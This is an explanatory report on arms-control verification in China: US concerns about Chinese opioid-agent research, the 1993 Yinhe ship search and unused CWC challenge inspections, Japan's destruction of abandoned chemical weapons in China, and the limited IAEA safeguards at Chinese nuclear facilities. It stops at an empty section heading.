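The United States is now concerned about China's research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins. Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, typically opioids related to fentanyl, that could be spread as an aerosol to knock people out. The dose that makes someone unconscious is close to the dose that stops them breathing. When Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, more than a hundred hostages died. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and some of them, including ricin, are on Schedule 1. Toxins also fall under the Biological Weapons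 Convention, and Washington makes a related complaint under that treaty.

This research is why the U.S. State Department could not certify China's compliance in its 2024 report, and American diplomats raised the issue at the OPCW that November. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in the April 2025 edition, the department said China "appears to be violating" the treaty. That wording is the newspaper's paraphrase and is stronger than the department's "cannot certify" of the year before.

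Concern about military research on fentanyl would remain even if China's declarations were complete and accurate. Fentanyl is not a scheduled chemical, and a laboratory working with a few grams of it falls far below the tonnage at which a plant must be declared. Because hospitals need anaesthetics and armies need antidotes, the treaty permits the research unless its purpose is to develop a weapon. Even a thorough inspection of the laboratory might not reveal how the military intended to use the results.

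The Foreign Ministry's 2023 report says that China opposes the research, development or use of chemical weapons by anyone under any circumstances. That statement answers the accusation in general terms but does not address the projects that concern the United States.

### The *Yinhe*

Chinese officials have a good reason to distrust American claims about chemical weapons. In late July 1993, US intelligence agencies concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, was carrying chemical weapon precursors. "We thought this was solid gold intelligence," a participant recalls in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). The president's daily intelligence briefing included the report, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on acting on it.

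The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature that January but was not yet in force, so the OPCW did not yet exist to inspect the ship. American warships and planes followed it while US diplomats looked for a Gulf state that would let it dock for a search. President Jiang Zemin told visiting US congressmen that the banned chemicals were not on board, and China offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai, according to The Independent.

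The search eventually began at Dammam in Saudi Arabia on 28 August. Chinese and Saudi inspectors went through all 600 containers while American observers watched, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993). On 4 September the State Department conceded that the inspection had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The department called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate" but defended the policy behind the search.

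China demanded an apology, and the state shipping line COSCO, which owned the ship, claimed $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation. The State Department refused, saying that China had consented to the search and that the United States had warned beforehand that it would accept no financial liability.

What went wrong is still disputed. Some US officials suggested that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals before the search, which the owners called "absolutely impossible", according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, thought Washington had walked into a trap. "We looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops," he said in the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*.

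Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, said sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the ship's original loading list but that Chinese customs had barred their export, according to the Stanford News Service. This is hearsay, but it would explain why intelligence officials were confident and why the search found nothing, without requiring a plot. It would also mean that Chinese export controls had worked.

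The underlying worry about Iran had some basis. In May 1997, less than a month after the treaty took effect, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese entities for selling Iran precursors and production equipment. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said there was no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Beijing called the sanctions "totally groundless".

### What China took from the search

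The *Yinhe* became Chinese diplomacy's standard example of what can happen when a powerful state demands an inspection based on its own intelligence. The Foreign Ministry began using the result on the day Washington conceded, stating that China had publicly promised not to make or possess chemical weapons and that it tightly controlled its chemical exports.

The *Yinhe* gave Chinese diplomats a case they could cite against intrusive inspections, but China had objected to them before the incident. In August 1992 its negotiator Hou Zhitong complained that the draft treaty would subject "an extremely large number" of irrelevant chemical facilities to declaration and verification. When Foreign Minister Qian Qichen signed the treaty in January 1993, six months before the accusation, he said that it had drawbacks, "especially concerning verification".

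China pressed that position in the negotiations on a nuclear test ban between 1994 and 1996, when it opposed letting a state's own intelligence trigger an on-site inspection. The final text was a compromise that lets a state rely on data from its own technical systems, such as satellites, but not on reports from spies. It also requires at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection.

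China makes the same argument about Syria in the Foreign Ministry's 2023 report. It says that conclusions about chemical attacks there must rest on "hard evidence" and that it opposes "political manipulation" by some states. China opposed the OPCW team set up to identify the attackers, and every year from 2018 to 2022 it voted against the OPCW budget that paid for this work.

The *Yinhe* incident is a strange argument against inspections, though, because the inspection cleared China. Washington largely discounted Jiang's denial until a search that American observers could watch supported it. The incident does discredit making a public accusation before checking it.

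### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The treaty's challenge inspection was meant for this kind of dispute. A member sends the OPCW a request naming the site and the suspected breach. Once the request arrives, the 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. China's diplomats got nearly the opposite rule in the test-ban treaty, where an inspection goes ahead only if a majority supports it.

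The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. The country may cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate over which rooms the team can enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The team can stay for up to 84 hours.

Governments have avoided challenge inspections even against states they openly accuse of cheating, most obviously because they might find nothing. Four and a half days is enough to move a small stock of chemicals or clean a laboratory, and a clean result would help a guilty state. The Executive Council can also consider whether the accuser should pay for an abusive inspection, which is similar to what COSCO wanted from Washington. The United States was embarrassed in that case even though a ship at anchor, which can be searched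 container by container, is much easier to inspect than a military base.

Requesting an inspection may also reveal how the accuser knew where to look. An agent who reported on one building in a military complex could be in danger once inspectors ask to see it.

A state that demands entry to a Chinese base should expect China to retaliate by demanding entry to one of its own. The United States has prepared for that possibility with a law that, according to the Arms Control Association, allows the president to refuse an inspection under the treaty. The law weakens any American demand for access elsewhere, because China could cite it to justify its own refusal.

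Governments also have milder options, such as asking for clarification through the OPCW, imposing sanctions or publishing their accusations. After Washington concluded that Sudan had used chemical weapons, United States (2025) welcomed Sudan's decision to investigate with its own committee and urged it to work with the OPCW. If Washington won't demand an inspection over the use of chemical weapons, it is very unlikely to demand one over laboratory research in China.

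Because the procedure has never been used, the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes governments less likely to make one. The threat of a request may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Meanwhile, the system depends on governments to admit what they have. Albania joined the treaty in 1994 but acknowledged its 16 tonnes of mustard agent only in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association.

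The treaty provides a legal way to inspect an undeclared military site in China, but no government has tried to use it. The same is true of sites in Russia and the United States. A refusal would at least be informative, but China has never had to decide whether to admit inspectors to such a site.

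## Japanese chemical weapons left in China and their supervised destruction

Before it surrendered in 1945, the Japanese army buried large numbers of chemical munitions in China or dumped them in rivers and lakes. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls these abandoned chemical weapons, meaning weapons that a state left on another state's territory without its consent. They have been found at more than 120 sites in 18 provinces and regions and have killed or injured more than 2,000 people since the war, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023). In 2003, building workers in Qiqihar dug up metal drums of mustard gas and cut them open for scrap. The gas poisoned 44 people, one of whom died, according to *Abandoned chemical weapons in China*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

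China is the injured party under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on abandoned weapons. It has to declare the weapons Japan left on its territory and let inspectors in, but Japan has to destroy them.

### Who does what

The treaty requires the state that abandoned the weapons to provide all the money, technology, experts and facilities needed to destroy them. The host state must provide "appropriate cooperation", and the OPCW verifies the work.

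Japan relies on China to choose and build the sites, transport the munitions, buy explosives, handle permits, and guard the stores, according to Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024) (ACW stands for abandoned chemical weapons). The Chinese military does much of this work, and China's Ministry of National Defence has had an office for it since 2012. The head of the office, Kong Li, told visiting diplomats in 2015 that the military's tasks were to help Japan dig up, identify and destroy the weapons, and to keep them in secure custody. His briefing appears in the OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Executive Council on the Visit* (2015), the fullest public description of the operation.

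China and Japan both declare the weapons to the OPCW. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12, according to the OPCW. Their trade figures for scheduled chemicals agree much less closely, with mismatches in most shipments. The close totals are only weak evidence that either is right, because Chinese and Japanese staff identify the weapons together. They do show that the two governments can agree on the project's records while quarrelling about it in public.

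### From the ground to the detonation chamber

Most of the weapons are found by accident. The Chinese authorities secure each find and notify Japan, which sends specialists to check it. When the pandemic stopped Japanese staff from travelling in 2020, China stored suspected weapons from four places, including one in Yunnan, in the far south-west, according to China's *Update on the Progress Towards the Completion of Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2020).

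Recovery is slow because the munitions are corroded and often mixed with other debris. In Dunhua, Jilin province, the project built four-metre walls around a scrap dealer's land to protect the neighbours. Crews dug up about 31,100 objects there, of which only 1,496 were abandoned chemical weapons.

Staff identify each object by examining its exterior and then X-raying its contents. At Haerbaling, a remote site in Jilin that holds the largest known burial, they X-rayed 1,050 stored objects in April and May 2015 and confirmed 1,041 as abandoned chemical weapons. Staff seal each confirmed weapon in an outer package and keep it in a guarded store until a destruction facility can take it.

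An "item" in the published totals is an object that has been through this process and that the two governments have declared. The totals leave out munitions still in the ground, suspected weapons awaiting identification, and contaminated soil. The OPCW counts these weapons by number, although it measured national stockpiles of the most dangerous weapons in tonnes.

The pits at Haerbaling are China's own work. A Chinese official told the 2015 delegation that after the war China lacked the expertise and money to destroy the munitions it found, so it moved them away from populated areas and buried them there. Japan destroys them in two ways:

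- In a controlled detonation chamber, staff attach explosive charges to a munition and blow it up, which destroys the agent. This suits larger shells and those with a big bursting charge.
- In a static detonation chamber, heat of more than 550°C sets the munition off, and an incinerator burns the resulting gases at 1,100°C. This suits smaller shells, which can go in by the batch.

In 2015 the two chambers could together destroy 48 shells a day of one common type, a 90mm round. The site closes in winter, when temperatures fall to minus 30°C. In 2021 Japan installed controlled detonation chambers with 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber, and they began operating in October 2022.

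Mobile facilities destroy weapons held in storehouses elsewhere. The first, at Nanjing, began work in 2010 and destroyed 35,681 items. Others followed at Shijiazhuang, Wuhan and Harbin. After the first round at Wuhan ended in 2015, Japan planned to ship that unit home for renovation and then send it to Harbin. Detonating the weapons leaves waste containing arsenic, an ingredient of several Japanese agents. In 2015 the two governments were storing this waste at Haerbaling because they had not agreed on how to treat it.

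### Five deadlines

China and Japan began joint investigations at Haerbaling in 1995. In July 1999 they signed a memorandum in which Japan acknowledged its duty to destroy all the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view*. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of 2007, which could be extended by five years. Japan did not begin destroying the weapons until 2010 and missed the extended deadline of 29 April 2012.

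On 15 February 2012, the OPCW's Executive Council let the work continue past that year's deadline under a destruction plan and welcomed visits by Council members to see the progress. The OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022) starts from that decision. After the 2012 decision, Japan missed target dates in 2016 and 2022. China also counts 2007 as a missed deadline, bringing its total to four.

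The pandemic caused part of the last delay. Work at Haerbaling stopped in early 2020 and resumed in May 2021, while the Harbin facility stayed closed until 2022. China continued some tasks without Japanese staff. At Japan's request, it moved contaminated waste from Shijiazhuang to the two north-eastern sites over almost 40 days, using up to 46 vehicles.

OPCW inspectors stayed away longer than the Japanese crews did. Japan reports in a paper on the project's progress that the inspectors held a virtual inspection of Haerbaling in 2022 and returned in person in April 2023, when they visited storehouses at Jiujiang and Wuhan. Japan therefore destroyed weapons for nearly two years with no inspector on site. China says it was making special arrangements in those same years to keep industry inspections going. The public accounts don't explain why the two kinds of inspection were handled differently.

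The current plan, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons*, dates from October 2022. It has firm dates for only some of its parts.

| Weapons | Target |
|---|---|
| Buried or stored at Haerbaling and in storehouses nearby | Destroy by the end of 2027 |
| In storehouses elsewhere and declared by the end of 2022 | Destroy by the end of 2027 |
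| Buried at Mudanjiang, Yichun and Dunhua | Best efforts to dig up by the end of 2025 |
| Buried at Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun | Agree a plan by the end of 2023; no date for finishing |
| Toxic agent at Liaoyuan | Start destroying in early 2026; finish "as early as possible" |

Even if Japan meets the 2027 date, the work will not be over. The plan lets the two governments ask the Council to approve a new schedule if something outside their control delays the work, or if crews destroy newly declared weapons ahead of older ones.

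The work remains dangerous. On 26 May 2026, chemical shells ruptured during an operation in Jilin and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers. In answer to a Japanese television reporter on 4 June, China's Foreign Ministry said that Chinese staff gave the workers first aid at the scene and took them to hospital, and that the workers went home on 29 May (Anadolu, *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China*, 2026).

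### How many weapons

Michii (2026), Japan's ambassador to the OPCW, told the Executive Council in March that Japan had declared 183,133 items and destroyed 149,378 by the end of February. The table compares these figures with earlier ones, including those OPCW (2019) published after a Council visit and Japan's figures for August 2025.

| Date | Declared | Destroyed | Left to destroy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
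| May 2015 | 52,573 | 37,956 | 14,617 | OPCW |
| May 2019 | About 76,300 | Over 53,500 | About 22,800 | OPCW |
| April 2023 | 98,293 | 65,894 | 32,399 | Japan |
| August 2024 | 127,425 | 105,405 | 22,020 | Japan |
| December 2024 | 153,665 | 118,620 | 35,045 | OPCW |
| August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 | 30,055 | Japan |
| February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 | Michii |

Other published totals seem to conflict with these mainly because they cover different dates or count different things. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘주머니 손’ 중국 외교부 국장, 일본에 전쟁 중 중국에 묻은 화학무기*, a South Korean newspaper report, says that Japan had dug up more than 118,000 munitions and destroyed 88,000 by the end of 2023. UDN's *2日人在陸處理遺留化武受傷*, a Taiwanese report relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, also gives 118,000, but as the number destroyed by the end of March 2025. Both reports fit the table, and the second matches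 the OPCW's total for the previous December because little destruction takes place in winter.

Japan's figures also add up. Its total of 105,405 items for August 2024 equals the 48,925 that the mobile facilities had destroyed plus the 56,480 destroyed at Haerbaling. The OPCW's head gave the same totals, rounded, the following month.

More than half of the destruction has taken place since April 2023. But crews have been finding weapons quickly, so the number left to destroy is slightly higher than it was then. The completion rate, about 82% in February 2026, depends on how much Japan has dug up and could fall if crews opened a large new pit.

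The main uncertainty is how much remains in the ground. OPCW (2017) cited an estimate of 330,000 items buried at Haerbaling, and Japanese officials had given a range of 300,000 to 400,000 two years earlier. By March 2023 crews had recovered 60,025 items at other sites. Even if every item found since then came from Haerbaling, the total recovered there would be about 123,000 by February 2026. The real number must be lower, because the burial site at Mudanjiang alone has yielded more than 20,000, according to Global Times' *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army*.

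If the estimate of 330,000 is right, more than 200,000 items are still buried at Haerbaling. Japan destroyed about 31,000 items from all sites in the 14 months to February 2026, which included one full working season. At that pace, the existing backlog would take little more than another season, but the items buried at Haerbaling would take more than six years. According to the South Korean report, more than 100,000 munitions are thought to remain underground, which would still take over three years. Japan can meet the 2027 target only if the estimates are much too high or the pace rises sharply.

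### Why the work is late

China says Japan has given it too little information and too little money. Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong complained to the 2015 delegation about the lack of information on burial sites, and the 2023 position paper says that as a result crews can only deal with weapons as they turn up. China also says Japan lacks the "political determination" to solve technical problems such as searching underwater, and wants Japan to clean up contaminated soil.

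Japan says it handed over military records in 1993, documents on arsenals and depots in 2005, and interviews with former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. Its officials told the 2015 delegation that almost all documents on the number of abandoned weapons had been lost. A Chinese representative said at that meeting that Japan had provided no information about where the weapons were buried or how many there were. By 2023 China was complaining that the information was not "comprehensive, detailed and accurate", which is easier to defend than the claim that Japan had provided none. Neither side can show whether useful records still exist in Japanese archives.

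Japan had spent about €3.1 billion by the end of its 2021 financial year, or more than €47,000 for each item it had destroyed by April 2023. It budgeted a record €488 million for 2022. This spending was substantial, but the project lacked capacity for years. Japan had destroyed 23,800 items at Haerbaling by March 2023, more than eight years after starting. With the larger chambers running, it destroyed another 32,680 there in the next 17 months. That supports China's argument that greater investment would have sped up the work.

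Spending has since fallen. Japan itself reported a 6.8% drop for 2025, according to the Gansu provincial government's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*, a Chinese report on the November 2025 meeting of treaty members. A year later, China's delegation said that the 2026 budget was 22% below 2025's and that Japan risked missing a fifth deadline, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The 22% figure comes from a party to the dispute, but Japan could easily refute it if it were false.

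Some of the delay came from conditions in China that Japan didn't control. In 2015 Haerbaling lacked the electricity to dig up weapons and destroy them at the same time. The mobile facility at Shijiazhuang stopped work in November 2014 after China reported possible dioxin emissions, and Japan then had to run tests in both countries to address the problem. China had also set 78 environmental standards for Haerbaling, which were reasonable for a plant that detonates chemical weapons but took time to meet.

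Japan and China sometimes disagreed on simple facts. Japan told the 2015 delegation that the five storage buildings at Haerbaling could hold 75,000 items, while China said 36,000. The plan for Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun was due by the end of 2023 but was still unfinished in September 2024 because the two sides could not reconcile their demands. Japan called the claim that it was solely responsible "unacceptable". That objection is fair, since the plan needs both governments' agreement, but it does not excuse the earlier missed deadlines.

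### What visitors and inspectors have seen

Delegations from the OPCW's Executive Council have made seven visits, in 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The 2022 visit was by video. A Chinese military arms control office took part, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022).

These visits are guided tours for diplomats that China and Japan arrange in advance. In 2015 the delegation met defence officials in Beijing and then went to Haerbaling, where it saw the command post, laboratories, medical unit and both burial pits, and watched staff X-ray a mock shell. Because destruction was under way, the visitors could not enter the restricted area around the chambers, but they watched an explosion through monitoring cameras. They learned that about 120 Japanese staff ran the destruction operations, with another 50 for each pit, and that about 190 Chinese staff supported the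 site.

The delegation praised the cooperation between the two sides, but some members said they were worried that the work would fall well behind schedule. Japan replied that it would revise the plan after the test period. The delegation did not say in its report which government was to blame, which is unsurprising because both hosts could add comments to the report.

OPCW inspectors visit the storage and destruction sites, use monitoring and recording equipment, and review documents. They had carried out 107 of these inspections in China by the end of 2016 and 168 by September 2024 (OPCW, 2024), the latest published figure. The 168 make up about a quarter of all OPCW inspections in China. The 13 inspections in 2024 took about 17 inspector-days each on average, twice as many as a visit to an ordinary chemical plant.

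China regularly admits foreign workers and international inspectors to sites that its military guards and helps to run. This is evidence that its armed forces can work beside Japanese crews for years, keep records that match another government's, and host visitors without apparent trouble. Nobody has reported that China refused an inspection team entry to one of these sites.

China has strong reasons to open the sites holding Japan's abandoned chemical weapons. The legal burden falls on Japan, and showing visitors pits full of corroded shells strengthens China's case about the war and about Japan's slowness. Inspections also help China check that Japan is destroying the weapons. The munitions are 80 years old and reveal nothing about China's present forces, and the Haerbaling facility was built for this work, so the military can keep anything sensitive elsewhere.

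In its requests to the treaty's 2023 review conference, China sought fewer visits to plants that handle flame-retardant chemicals but asked the OPCW to maintain its resources for verifying the destruction of the Japanese weapons.

Access has at least continued since relations between China and Japan deteriorated in November 2025 after a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese officials have avoided some meetings with Japanese officials, but Japanese crews were still working in Jilin in May 2026. That July, Liu Jinsong, a senior Chinese diplomat known for his hard line on Japan, visited Haerbaling and told the Japanese managers there to work faster.

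## IAEA safeguards at Chinese nuclear facilities

China permits IAEA inspectors at its civil nuclear facilities, whereas it wants international inspectors at the sites where Japan abandoned chemical shells. The IAEA applies safeguards at few of the facilities China offers. China had listed 30 facilities as open to safeguards by April 2026, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In 2022 the IAEA was applying safeguards at two Chinese facilities, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project of Hiroshima's local government.

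### Why the rules differ for nuclear-weapon states

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, as China did in 1964. Members without that status must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so that the IAEA can report it if a government diverts some to make a bomb. The treaty lets China keep its bombs, so the IAEA would have little reason to report a diversion there. China also has military plants that make warhead material, so it doesn't need to divert any from civilian power stations.

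During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their companies and expose commercial secrets, while American and British competitors escaped both. The United States and Britain responded in December 1967 by offering to open their own civil plants to inspection. The American safeguards agreement took effect in December 1980 and the Chinese one in 1989, before China joined the NPT. The offers spread the burden of inspections, and nobody expected them to reveal much about weapons.

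### From the list to withdrawal

China controls the first and last steps of the procedure. It begins by giving the IAEA a list of facilities. The current list of 30 includes pressurised-water, heavy-water, high-temperature gas-cooled and research reactors, an enrichment plant and a line that makes fuel elements. The Foreign Ministry does not name the facilities. China had 59 power reactors in operation in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but the IAEA often counts two reactors at one site as a single facility, so it is hard to work out what share of the industry China has offered.

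For each facility the IAEA picks from the list, China sends design information, which helps inspectors decide what to measure and where to put seals and cameras. The inspectors check China's accounts for the site with a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and measures 519 kg at the end, one kilogram is missing. Inspectors check whether errors in weighing and sampling could explain the difference, as they often can at a plant that handles uranium as gas or powder. They also compare the missing amount with the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Ordinary reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies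 that inspectors can count.

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it conducts in any nuclear-weapon state, according to Hiroshima for Peace, so there are no public figures for China. Worldwide, inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Governments on the IAEA's Board see more detail in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, which the IAEA does not publish in full. The Board discussed the 2025 edition on 9 June 2026, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't compare the number of IAEA inspections in China with the OPCW's 508 visits to Chinese factories.

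The best public evidence that inspectors get into Chinese facilities is the IAEA's yearly conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that, in all five nuclear-weapon states, the material under safeguards in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards in a way the agreements allow. It could hardly have concluded this if China had kept its inspectors out. For 75 other states, it drew the much stronger conclusion that all the nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. China has sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors continuously since 1984, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026), so it would have a say in the outcome if a dispute over access in China reached the Board.

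The final step is withdrawal from safeguards. The IAEA's conclusion covers all five nuclear-weapon states in one sentence, so a reader can't tell which of them withdrew anything that year.

Some countries outside the NPT have less freedom to do this. Pakistan's safeguards operate under an older set of IAEA rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under those rules, safeguards follow the material and any plutonium a reactor makes from it. They end only in certain cases, such as when the country returns the material to its supplier, uses it up, or puts an equivalent amount under safeguards in its place.

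The IAEA's list of safeguarded facilities for 2023 includes seven Pakistani power reactors, six of which China built. China requires IAEA safeguards on its nuclear exports. Inspectors therefore have firmer rights at Chinese-built reactors in Pakistan than at reactors of the same design in China.

### Ten facilities in five countries

The IAEA selects few facilities for safeguards in any nuclear-weapon state. The table combines Hiroshima for Peace's summary for 2022 with the site names in the IAEA's list for 2023.

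| State | Facilities under safeguards | Number |
|---|---|---|
| China | A power reactor; the Shaanxi enrichment plant | 2 |
| France | The Melox plant, which makes fuel containing plutonium; the La Hague reprocessing plant; the Georges Besse II enrichment plant | 3 |
| Russia | A uranium store at Angarsk | 1 |
| United Kingdom | The Capenhurst enrichment plant; two stores at Sellafield | 3 |
| United States | A plutonium store at Savannah River | 1 |

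In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards at 15 facilities in Taiwan, more than in all five nuclear-weapon states combined in 2022. The 2023 list included 32 power reactors in South Korea, counting closed and planned ones.

Limited funding is one reason the IAEA chooses so few Chinese facilities to inspect. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General writes that the Department of Safeguards has to work within its existing resources. A week at a Chinese power station takes an inspector away from countries where diverting nuclear material would create a new nuclear-armed state.

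The IAEA's planning method also gives it little reason to inspect in China. For each state, its staff identify the possible routes to enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They concentrate inspections on the shorter routes and on the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. This makes sense for states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Brazil, but China tested its first bomb in 1964. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of the method for 45 states and was adapting it for other states without nuclear weapons. It planned to consider the voluntary-offer states, including China, only after that.

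Most of the ten selected facilities handle enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which fits this approach. The only power reactor on the list is China's demonstration high-temperature reactor, and its novelty may explain the choice. The Foreign Ministry says the IAEA selected it and that the two sides then worked out a safeguards method for it. The fuel is a bed of hundreds of thousands of graphite balls, slightly smaller than tennis balls, which move through the core while the reactor runs, so inspectors can't count them as they would count fuel assemblies. The IAEA is preparing for reactors of this type elsewhere, so the work in China gave it useful practice.

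The selection also changes over time. Hiroshima for Peace lists a Chinese research reactor among the selected facilities for 2021 but not for 2022. The lists don't show whether the IAEA stopped selecting the reactor or China withdrew it.

### Fast reactors, reprocessing and newer enrichment plants

Foreign governments care most about the plants that could make warhead material. China has a small experimental fast reactor near Beijing and has been building two larger ones at Xiapu, on the south-east coast. A fast reactor can turn uranium into plutonium very well suited to weapons. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. China has a pilot reprocessing plant in Gansu province and has been building larger ones there. It has also added enrichment plants that use its own centrifuges.

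No public record shows the Xiapu reactors or any reprocessing plant on China's list of facilities offered for safeguards. The Foreign Ministry's description mentions neither type, but it may be incomplete because it introduces its examples with "including". The experimental reactor could be on the list as one of the "research reactors". The ministry refers to "a uranium enrichment plant", in the singular, which suggests that China has not offered its other enrichment sites.

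The IAEA's list of facilities selected for safeguards in 2023 includes no Chinese research reactor, fuel fabrication plant, reprocessing plant or separate storage facility. The only Chinese enrichment plant on it is the one in Shaanxi, where Russia supplied the first centrifuges. China has since enlarged that site, and the list doesn't show whether safeguards cover every hall. The power reactor selected in 2022 was almost certainly not a fast reactor, because the Xiapu fast reactors were still under construction.

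The IAEA knows how to inspect fast reactors and reprocessing plants. It safeguards the Japanese fast reactors Joyo and Monju and Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. In the year to June 2025, it approved a new way of checking spent fast-reactor fuel at a Japanese facility. If China offered the Xiapu reactors for inspection, the IAEA would have the expertise to inspect them but might need more funding.

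### What the Additional Protocol adds

China's Additional Protocol is mainly about other countries, whereas the standard text requires a state to describe its own nuclear industry in detail, including research that uses no nuclear material, the buildings on each nuclear site, uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It also lets inspectors visit many of these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

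China mainly reports on its dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, such as equipment exports and joint research. The IAEA can compare these reports with the other state's declarations. If China reports selling a component that the buyer never mentions, the IAEA has a lead. The OPCW compares importers' and exporters' figures for chemicals in a similar way. Such reports from China could have helped in the case of Iran, which imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it. The IAEA established the facts only in 2003.

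The Chinese protocol gives inspectors little or no additional access to sites inside China, and it doesn't require China to declare its whole domestic nuclear industry. These limits are the main difference from the American version. A secret centrifuge factory in China that sold nothing abroad could fall outside the Chinese protocol's terms.

The United States accepted the whole standard text of the Additional Protocol but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. In principle, the US declaration must therefore include American companies that make centrifuge parts for civilian use, but the exclusion is broad and the American government decides when to use it. The British protocol lies between the Chinese and American ones. Like China's, it is meant mainly to help the IAEA find hidden programmes in states without nuclear weapons, but it also allows inspectors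 to make follow-up visits to places in Britain. The current British text took effect on 31 December 2020, after Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear body that had been party to the earlier one.

The Foreign Ministry points out that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring its protocol into force, in March 2002, almost seven years before the United States. China deserves some credit for being first, but it also had much less to implement. The protocol's main effect within China may be that having to report exports to the IAEA gives the government a reason to keep track of them.

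### The dispute over what China leaves out

China argues that it does more for safeguards than it is required to. It has taken part in the IAEA's support programme for safeguards since 2007, analyses samples for the agency's network of laboratories, and runs a training centre with the agency. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) lists China among 24 countries in the 2024–25 support programme. The Foreign Ministry says safeguards must rest on "impartiality and objectivity". China also holds that transparency should depend on each country's security situation, which would justify keeping some plants off the list.

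China's position has a reasonable legal basis. It promised to offer civil facilities of its choosing, and it has offered 30. The IAEA has not selected most of them for inspection, and China could point to this if asked for a longer list. Russia has run large fast reactors for decades, but its only selected facility is a uranium store.

Critics object to China's choice of which plants it offers for safeguards. Most of the 30 are ordinary reactors, whose spent fuel is a poor source of weapons plutonium and must be reprocessed before it can be used in weapons. The fast reactors and reprocessing plants carry the greater risk, and the Pentagon has warned that China could use them to make plutonium for its growing arsenal. China says they are for producing electricity and recycling fuel. China has also stopped publishing its civil plutonium holdings and had not submitted its figures for 2024, according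 to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

China would have a plausible security reason for keeping inspectors away from the pilot reprocessing plant, because it stands in the complex where China once made plutonium for weapons. That reason doesn't apply to Xiapu, a newer site on the coast that China describes as civilian. If the plutonium is for power stations, China would lose little by offering the reactors there for safeguards. Inspecting them would also be a better use of the IAEA's time than inspecting another ordinary reactor. France and Britain already accept safeguards on civil plutonium.

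Even then, China could withdraw the plutonium from safeguards and use it in warheads. Safeguards would let the agency know about the withdrawal, though its confidentiality rules might keep everyone else from finding out.

The comparison with Britain and France also supports the critics' case. Euratom inspects French civil plants, and a domestic regulator has run Britain's safeguards system since the country left Euratom, so both countries have a second layer of checks on civil material. China belongs to no such regional inspectorate.

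Some governments object to the special treatment of all nuclear-weapon states. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Indonesia told an NPT meeting in May 2025 that exempting any material or facility from safeguards was fundamentally incompatible with the Additional Protocol. Indonesia may have been referring to nuclear-powered submarines, but taken literally, its objection covers China, the United States and the other three nuclear-weapon states.

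### The safety mission of July 2025

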